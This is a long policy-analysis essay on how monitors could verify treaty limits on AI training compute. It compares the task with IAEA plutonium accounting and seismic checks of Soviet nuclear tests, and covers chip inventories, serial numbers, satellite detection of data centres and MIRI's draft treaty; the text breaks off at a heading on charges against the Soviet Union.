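If the operator measured perfectly and nothing was missing, the result would be zero. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, it never is, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and tanks. A thief can exploit this by removing so little plutonium that the loss looks like measurement error. Inspectors therefore compare the result with its standard deviation, σ, to judge whether error alone could explain it.

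The IAEA has to choose how often to raise a false alarm and how often to miss a loss of nuclear material, a choice that also arises with estimates of training compute. According to the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the false-alarm probability is usually set at 5% or less, and a detection probability of 90% counts as high and 20% as low. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability.

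From these two choices follows the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably catch. The calculation is the same as for training runs, except that these errors add instead of multiplying. An alarm line at 1.645σ gives 5% false alarms, and a loss L must exceed that line by another 1.645σ to be caught 95% of the time:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

Other choices change the multiple, but not by much.

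| False-alarm rate | Loss caught half the time | Loss caught 90% of the time | Loss caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6σ | 2.9σ | 3.3σ |
| 1% | 2.3σ | 3.6σ | 4.0σ |

### Why accounting fails at a large plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from it. The IAEA expects a well-run plant to balance its plutonium accounts with a standard deviation of 1% of the amount processed. That is precise for measurements of a radioactive liquid, but the error in kilograms grows with the size of the plant, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg.

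For a commercial plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the expected standard deviation of 1% is 80 kg. An annual balance would therefore reliably reveal only a loss of at least 3.3 × 80, or about 260 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to 6%. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the operator would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput. At the expected 1%, only a plant that handled less than about 240 kg a year could meet the goal by accounting alone.

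One remedy is to close the balance more often, which the agency calls near-real-time accountancy. With weekly balances, the same plant would handle about 154 kg per period. If the error were still 1%, inspectors could detect a loss of 5 kg in one week. In practice the error would be larger, because the plutonium still inside the equipment is hard to measure and its amount doesn't fall when the period is shortened. A 5% false-alarm rate per balance would also produce two or three false alarms a year. And a thief could still take 150 g a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation, and have about 8 kg by the end of the year.

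Adding up the weekly results can help inspectors detect slow theft. The smallest annual loss they could reliably catch would fall from 260 kg to about 37 kg if the errors in those results were entirely random, but would stay at 260 kg if the errors came from one badly calibrated instrument.

The agency therefore stopped relying on the balance alone. Its agreements describe accounting as the measure of fundamental importance, but inspectors also use seals and surveillance such as cameras. At plants that handle large amounts of plutonium, the agreements allow for continuous inspection, in which inspectors watch key operations and record the operator's data in real time. A broken seal is just as evident at a plant that processes ten tonnes as at one that processes a hundred kilograms.

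### Looking for 100,000 missing chips

A treaty on AI chips would need its own significant quantity. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, 100,000 H100e is a reasonable choice, since that many chips could reach the cap in less than a year. This is 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. In that respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because plutonium's significant quantity, 8 kg, is only 0.1% of the large plant's annual throughput.

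Suppose that every state declares its chips and that inspectors confirm the declared number exactly. The only error is then in the estimate of how many chips exist. By the same rule, the monitor could catch 100,000 missing H100e only if the standard deviation of that estimate were

100,000 / 3.3 ≈ 30,000 H100e, or 0.15% of 20 million.

A typical Epoch AI estimate has an uncertainty of 25%, more than 160 times what the plutonium standard would allow. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 25% applies to a single estimate. The monitor needs the total, in which independent errors for different chipmakers partly cancel.

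How far they cancel depends on how the total is divided among the makers. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart of sales in the last quarter of 2025, gives Nvidia 65.5% of the computing power. Google's share works out at about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei have about 5% or less each. If the whole stock has the same mix, and each maker's estimate has an independent error of 25%, the error of the total is

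25% × √(0.655² + 0.216² + 0.050² + 0.049² + 0.029²) ≈ 17%.

The error of the total is not much lower than 25% because Nvidia's chips make up most of the total. But Epoch AI knows Nvidia's sales better than any other maker's. If the error for Nvidia is 10%, which fits the two comparisons with Huang's figures, the error of the total falls to about 9%.

| Assumption | Standard deviation of the total | Smallest hidden stock caught at 95% (H100e) |
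|---|---|---|
| 25% for every maker, all errors shared | 25% | 16 million |
| 25% for every maker, errors independent | 17% | 11 million |
| 10% for Nvidia and 25% for the others, independent | 9% | 5.7 million |
| As accurate as plutonium accounting | 1% | 660,000 |
| Accurate enough to find 100,000 H100e | 0.15% | 100,000 |

The simple formula is only approximate for errors as large as those in the first two rows, but a more exact one would not change the conclusion. Even under the third assumption, a violator could hide a quarter of the world's AI chips and still have a fair chance of going undetected. If 100,000 H100e were missing, the chance of an alarm would be less than one percentage point above the false-alarm rate, as with the 8 kg of plutonium. A chip count that met the plutonium standard would be just accurate enough to detect a stock the size of Epoch AI's median estimate of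 all AI chips smuggled to China.

The monitor would also have to decide what to count, and several of the choices involve far more than 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Nvidia reportedly had another 700,000 unsold H200s in stock. Epoch AI leaves out makers that it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's computing power, which could still mean more than a million H100e. It also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that owners have scrapped. If these made up 1% of the total, the balance would be wrong by 200,000 H100e.

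Makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or nearly 50,000 a day, so two sides that ended their counts two days apart could disagree by nearly 100,000. The stock has grown a great deal since. At that quarter's pace, it would be about 38 million H100e by the end of 2026, and the monitor would need a standard deviation of 0.08%.

Restricting the balance to one country makes the total smaller, which allows a larger percentage error, but it also requires an estimate of the chips that cross the border. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Detecting 100,000 H100e in that stock would require a standard deviation of 1.5% of the total. The interval for smuggled chips alone corresponds to a standard deviation of about 400,000 H100e, or 20% of the total.

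### Serial numbers and factory records

A good objection to this comparison is that chips are separate objects that anyone with access can count, and they can carry serial numbers. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a liquid that operators have to weigh and sample. The IAEA itself treats countable items differently. If a site holds only sealed items, such as fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation.

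Factories already have most of the necessary information. TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes into them. If these manufacturers and the chip designers gave an inspectorate their production records, it could check the serial number of every chip made against the list of chips declared. A standard deviation of 0.15% would no longer be a demanding target, because a careful count of numbered objects has no measurement error.

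Inspectors would then have to check that the declared chips are really where their owners claim, but they would not have to look at all of them. The IAEA's formula for the size of a random sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where N is the number of declared items, d is the number that are missing or fake, and β is the acceptable chance of finding none of them. With 20 million declared chips, 100,000 of them missing, and β at 5%, n is about 600. So inspectors who could examine any 600 chips of their choosing, at short notice, would achieve what no outside estimate of the total can. If only 1,000 chips were missing, they would need to examine about 60,000.

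Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 chips amounts to about 111,000 H100e, almost exactly the amount that could go missing from the global balance undetected. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. But at this smaller scale, an import record and site inspections were enough for Nvidia to establish which chips needed explaining.

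Outsiders can make a cruder comparison using trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a pattern Epoch AI calls consistent with smuggling. The IAEA runs the same check on nuclear shipments. It compares what one state reports sending with what another reports receiving, and lists every mismatch above 0.002 of a significant quantity, or 16 grams for plutonium. With a significant quantity of 100,000 H100e, the equivalent threshold for chips would be 200 H100e, far too few to show up in customs statistics recorded in dollars.

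Serial numbers can be copied. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Allen cites an investigation by the news site The Information, which reported that smugglers preparing for inspections had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspectorate would need chips whose identity it could check electronically, or seals that are hard to forge. It would also have to account for the 20 million H100e sold before any treaty existed, many of them through resellers who may not have kept records of where each chip went.

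A bigger obstacle is that the records are private. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible counterparts for AI. One is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which companies would list the chips and other equipment in each data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because it requires an international body with the power to demand the lists.

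Factory records are also reliable only if the manufacturer reports honestly. TSMC sells to competing customers and has little reason to hide chips for any of them. Huawei designs its own chips, increasingly has them made in China, and runs data centres that use them. If the Chinese government wanted to keep some of those chips secret, it could leave them off both the production list and the declaration, and the two would still match. A foreign monitor would then have to rely on outside estimates of Huawei's output, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 805,000 chips.

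## Low thresholds in a draft superintelligence treaty, and the search for undeclared sites

Chips that a manufacturer leaves out of its accounts still need a building, electricity and cooling, so an outsider might find the site without knowing how many chips exist. The chance of finding it depends mostly on its size, which depends on the cap the owner wants to exceed. Exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP takes one of the world's larger AI data centres, while exceeding 10^24 FLOP, the lowest cap in any of the proposals, takes a few hundred chips.

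### What the draft treaty would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that lowest cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and check each other's compliance.

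Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Existing models could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are free to download, so a treaty couldn't take them back, but it could limit their further training.

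The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break this rule by accident.

Under the hardware rule, an undeclared site with 100 H100s violates the treaty whatever its chips are calculating. An outside monitor only has to find the site and establish that it holds AI chips. It doesn't need to estimate utilisation, number format or the length of a run, and even if its chip count were wrong by a factor of three, the site would still be above the limit.

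### Why the thresholds are so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly but, like the regulators, use compute as a proxy. They set the cap at a level where they expect models built with current algorithms to be safe. It is a third of the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

They also want a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If that continued, in three years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that need 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore bans research that would improve the algorithms. They admit that this ban is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

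The limit of 16 chips follows from the compute thresholds. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the same chips would need 18 days and about five years. Under either assumption, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could pass the monitored threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the banned one. The draft leaves chips that could perform runs just above 10^22 FLOP outside monitored sites, so the duty to report those runs depends largely on the owners' honesty.

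All these figures are the authors' best guesses, and a technical body could propose changes to them once the agreement was in force.

### The case that verification is practical

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition could verify these limits because advanced AI needs large numbers of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. The coalition would then have to search only for existing chips, most of which are in relatively few large data centres.

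The authors expect the search to get harder as sites get smaller. They consider sites with more than 100,000 H100e hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters below 100 may become "quite difficult". In a later post answering the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI's team says only that large covert projects would be hard to hide.

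Open sources play a small part in the plan. An appendix lists eleven methods for locating chips and rates each one for clusters of different sizes. The next table gives the ratings for seven of these methods when one state is checking another. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results.

| Source of information | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
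| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating | No rating |
| Electricity data | Very useful | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
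| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

Images drop off the list of methods somewhere between 1,000 and 100 H100e. The remaining methods need legal powers, access to company records, or people willing to talk. The rating for whistleblowers also looks too favorable at the bottom of the range because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces.

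The draft gives two different deadlines for the search. Its main text requires each country to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. The appendix sets its deadlines close to the time a cluster would need to finish a banned run.

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for registration | Time for a cluster of that size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
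|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

The registration deadlines work for clusters just above each size in the table, but not for those just below it. For example, a cluster of 99 H100s falls under the two-year deadline, but under the paper's assumptions it could finish six banned training runs of four months each before anyone had to register it.

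### How large a site a violator needs

The number of chips a violator needs depends on how long it is willing to train. In 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. The table below divides four thresholds by that figure to get the number of chips, and allows 1 kW of power per chip, including the chip's share of the server. The last column instead assumes that the violator trains for a year in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

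| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Power of that site | H100s for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | 32 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | 320 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | 3,200 |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | 32,000 |

Violating the draft's cap would therefore take about 30 to 300 H100s. Most of that range is near or below 100 H100e, where Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult.

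### How small a site satellite images can reveal

The best public evidence on finding unknown sites comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

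Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many sites above 10 MW the test included, so the program's perfect score on them is hard to interpret. If there were ten, a program that finds only three in four such sites would still have a 6% chance of finding them all. The failures on small sites are no stronger evidence, since a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row 6% of the time. They also don't report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, which matters just as much in a search.

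However, a limit near 10 MW has a good physical basis. A site of that size, with about 10,000 H100s, fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are rare on small buildings. According to American survey data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

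A site with 1,000 H100s, or about 1 MW, can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper images wouldn't help find sites this small, because nothing about them looks unusual from above.

A limit of 10,000 H100s corresponds to a training run of

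10,000 × 3.5 × 10^21 = 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Above this crossing point, a violator in a hurry needs a site that satellite images would probably reveal, whereas a site for a smaller run could pass for an ordinary building. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal is below the crossing point, so a violator could exceed it without building a conspicuous site. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about three times the crossing point.

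The crossing point depends on how long the violator trains and on what hardware. A one-year run in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would raise it to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so images alone would no longer be enough to verify a cap of 10^26. More efficient chips also raise it. A 10 MW site could support about 12,000 H100e at Stargate Abilene's 0.81 kW per H100e, but fewer than 5,000 at the 2.1 kW of Huawei's Horinger site.

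In 100 days, a violator with a site at the limit of what images can reveal could train a model with 35 times the compute that the MIRI draft allows, almost as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 35-fold increase in compute is equivalent to a little over three years of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues built a margin into their cap of 10^24 FLOP, so a violation slightly above it might do no great harm, but the margin would not cover the largest runs that images could miss.

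### False alarms in a search of many buildings

As with training runs, false alarms outnumber true ones when almost every building the monitor checks complies with the treaty. The monitor must search more buildings when looking for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A commercial database that Bordelon describes in a Princeton library guide lists more than 13,000 data centres of all kinds, which falls within the second range.

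The count of data centres above 10 MW is probably too low, because it leaves out many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, although that category may include some below 10 MW.

Below about 1 MW, the monitor has to search beyond known data centres, because an undeclared site may look like any commercial building. The table shows the expected number of false alarms for three sizes of search.

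| False-positive rate | 1,000 large data centres | 30,000 data centres of all sizes | 1 million commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose one of the million buildings is a hidden AI site and the detector recognises such sites 95% of the time. With a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be excellent for a program that reads satellite images, only about one alarm in 10,500 would be genuine. To make half the alarms genuine, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

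Past treaties give a sense of how many alarms inspectors could follow up. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, the 1991 nuclear arms reduction treaty, and that the IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities. An inspectorate on that scale could visit every large data centre in the world, if states let it in, and could check the 300 alarms in the middle of the table, but it could not check 10,000.

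A monitor can narrow the list by keeping only the buildings flagged by both images and electricity records. If the two methods err independently and each wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, both would flag only 100 in a million. If each method alone found 95% of hidden sites, the monitor would still find about 90%. Inspectors could then visit the 100 buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise recommends combining images and public reports with inspections of suspect sites.

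This works only if each sign distinguishes AI sites from other buildings. Electricity use is less distinctive than the high rating from Scher and colleagues suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady load of 10 MW could also come from a paper mill, a chip factory, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW each. A site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

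*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Clymer's program looks for data centres in general, most of which break no rule in the draft. A monitor that found an undeclared 10 MW data centre would have a reason to ask about it, but not yet evidence of a violation.

### How many sites researchers have found

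Epoch AI's database of data centres shows what a small team can find from public information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first version in November, with 13 American sites that together held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by early December the share was 46%.

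Coverage tripled in about a year, so the original 15% was low more because Epoch AI had searched little than because it couldn't find more. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, but the ten sites added since September raised coverage by only two percentage points, presumably because the world's total was also growing.

Even at 46% coverage, the database would miss about 18 million of the roughly 33 million H100e that would be running by the end of 2026 if sales continued at the pace of late 2025. A violator of the MIRI draft's cap would need 290 H100e. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and to those that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. But a monitor with only this database could not tell which missing sites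 were secret.

Epoch AI also seldom searches images without a lead. It learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts looked through images of Madison County, noticed a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse or factory, they look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation.

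Epoch AI's analysts sometimes find sites by chance. While examining a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But those companies weren't trying to hide. Epoch AI's success therefore shows how well outsiders can find sites that have been mentioned in public, or that are next to one, but not how likely they are to find a site that nobody has mentioned.

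China is the largest gap in the September database. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, had published the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres. Epoch AI sets a higher standard of evidence, since it analyses each site's power and equipment, and the two counts may use different definitions of an AI data centre. Still, the longer list suggests that a monitor with enough people who read Chinese could learn far more than Epoch AI's three entries imply.

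Statisticians can estimate how many sites a list has missed by comparing it with a second, independent list. If one team finds 80 sites, another finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. The teams have found 100 different sites between them, so about 20 remain. The method assumes that every site is equally easy to find. Secret sites, which are the ones a treaty monitor needs to count, would probably be missing from both lists, and the estimate would then be too low.

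### Chips traced to owners but not to buildings

Researchers have traced more chips to their owners than to the buildings that house them. Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million to particular companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Of the remaining 4.5 million H100e, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace most of these as well, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

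That bound is too loose to help verify compliance with any of the proposed caps. A million H100e could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is more than three times the highest cap and enough for more than 3,000 separate runs at the cap in the MIRI draft.

The remaining million may not even be an upper bound. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers rent at least part of their computing power. A company's total also doesn't show where its chips are. If a known owner, or the government it answers to, decided to break a treaty, it could build the hidden cluster from the 15.7 million that researchers have already traced. The figures are also estimates. The better case worked out earlier for the total from company accounts was a standard deviation of 9%. For 20.2 million H100e, that is about 1.8 million, which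 is larger than the million that supposedly remains.

The ownership data is more useful for deciding whom to ask about chips that can't be located. If a monitor knows that a company bought 500,000 H100e but can locate only 300,000, it can ask the company where the other 200,000 are. It can't do this for chips whose buyer is unknown.

### Why the search fails first as thresholds fall

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: controlling the chips at monitored sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that finding hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail as thresholds drop. Inspectors who control a known site can cut its power if every other safeguard fails, and a coalition that can't track new chips can halt production at the few factories that make them. Neither remedy depends much on the size of a violation,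 but smaller sites are harder to find because they have fewer distinguishing features and more buildings to blend in with.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders and governments could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if the owners did nothing to hide them. Concealment would lower the chance of detection at every size. They think it would make hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e impossible to rule out, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Under the earlier assumptions, such sites could perform between 3.5 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a determined violator might be able to exceed even a cap of 10^26 FLOP without being detected.

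They caution that the limit of 10,000 H100e rests on Clymer's analysis alone, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not that it is impossible below it. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in published research. They describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain. They consider only whether each task is technically possible, not whether states would permit it or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic searches.

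The dispute with Scher and colleagues is mainly about small sites. Both groups think that large sites can be found and that small ones can't, at least from outside. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding the small ones because they count on company records, informants and police powers. Those may well work against a private company in a cooperative country. But when the government itself is the violator, it controls the police and can withhold the records, so foreign monitors must depend on informants and their own intelligence services.

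Monitoring could get easier over time. If the coalition actually tracked every new chip, it would need to search only for chips made before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip has a useful life of a few years, so a hidden stock would slowly wear out with no replacements.

Better algorithms would work in the opposite direction, and probably faster. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after three years a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could train models that would take 27,000 H100s today. Satellites can find sites of 10,000 H100e. If violators needed sites that large when a treaty began, within about two years the coalition would have to look for sites of 1,000 H100e. The MIRI draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this. The coalition would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers to enforce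 it.

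## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

No state has yet had to check another country's compliance with a compute limit from outside that country, but the United States spent more than a decade checking a limit on Soviet nuclear tests that way. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, which is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit from 31 March 1976.

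For most of that time American scientists had no access to Soviet tests. They estimated the yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union, and officials usually gave the error as a factor of two.

### From seismic waves to yield

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how seismologists did this. They first measured the P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound does and arrive before any others. From these they calculated a magnitude:

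magnitude = log10(A / T) + distance correction

A is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds and T is the duration of one cycle. After averaging the magnitude over many stations, they converted it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size, mostly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US government kept its own version secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this one for large explosions in Nevada:

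log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

A seismic magnitude of 5.7 corresponds to a yield of 150 kilotons. If the magnitude estimate is only 0.1 too high, the yield estimate will be a third too high.

Seismologists could reduce the error by also measuring waves that travel along the Earth's surface and waves trapped in the crust. At the Nevada site, the three methods had error factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13. Their random errors were independent, so a weighted average of all three had an error factor of 1.33.

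The Office of Technology Assessment put the error in yield estimates for Soviet tests at a factor of 2 using P waves alone and 1.5 to 1.6 using several methods. It expected the error to fall to 1.3 if the two countries also calibrated the Soviet site by setting off explosions of known yield there.

### The chance of catching a test above the limit

The Office's factors describe 95% intervals, so they have to be converted to the 90% used for the error factor k. On a bell curve,

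k = F^(1.645 / 1.96),

where F is the factor at 95%. A factor of 2 becomes 1.8. The table applies the same detection arithmetic as for training runs, with the alarm line set so that a test of exactly 150 kilotons causes a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Method | F (95%) | k (90%) | Alarm line | Chance of an alarm at 200 kt | Chance of an alarm at 300 kt | Test caught with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
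| P waves only | 2 | 1.8 | 268 kt | 20% | 62% | 480 kt |
| Several methods | 1.5 | 1.4 | 211 kt | 40% | 96% | 296 kt |
| Several methods, calibrated site | 1.3 | 1.25 | 187 kt | 69% | over 99% | 233 kt |

Using P waves alone, the United States would usually have missed a single test a third above the limit, and would have missed one at twice the limit more than a third of the time. The factor-of-two uncertainty accepted in 1974 was larger than it sounds today, because it referred to a 90% interval. With k = 2, the chance of an alarm at 300 kilotons is 50%.

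The Office of Technology Assessment was more optimistic. It calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or below, and that three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all measuring that low. But a monitor that objected to every reading above 150 would also object to half of all permitted tests at the limit. If it objected only to readings above 268 kilotons, three 300-kiloton tests would all go unchallenged about 5% of the time.

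Both calculations assume that the error varies independently from one test to the next. But the Office attributed most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests to bias. That bias turned out to make Soviet tests look larger than they were. If it had made them look smaller, repeated violations would have been much harder to catch than calculated.

### The rock beneath the test sites

Nevada lies above unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well. So an explosion there produces a higher magnitude than an equal one in Nevada, and anyone who applies the Nevada formula to it will overestimate its yield.

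American scientists had early evidence from one of their own tests that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields at other sites. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

To correct for the rock, seismologists subtract a fixed amount, the bias, from each Soviet magnitude before converting it to a yield. The dispute was about how much to subtract. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves with surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves. A bias of about 0.45 made the two estimates agree at Semipalatinsk, and a method based on the travel times of P waves gave the same value. A third method reportedly gave 0.35.

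The US government applied no correction until 1977, when it adopted a bias of 0.2. The Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that a correction was necessary but, according to van der Vink and Paine, deliberately chose a low value to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The next table shows the effect of this choice on a test of magnitude 6.2, the level the largest Soviet tests reached in the years after 1976.

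| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kt |
| 0.2, the US government's value from 1977 | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 173 kt |

If the true bias was between 0.35 and 0.45, the government's value for the bias made a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of 230 to 310 kilotons. With estimates based on P waves alone and an alarm threshold of 268 kilotons, the false-alarm rate for such a test would have risen from 5% to between 34% and 65%.

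Even with the largest correction, the yield in the table exceeds 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five large tests at Semipalatinsk, and suggested that local rock properties or a slightly wrong formula might explain the excess. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a bias of 0.35 and evidently a different conversion formula. They also included surface waves where they could, and got an average of 150 kilotons for the six largest tests there. Estimates could therefore differ by tens of kilotons even among scientists who agreed that the government's correction was too small.

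### The charges against the Soviet Union

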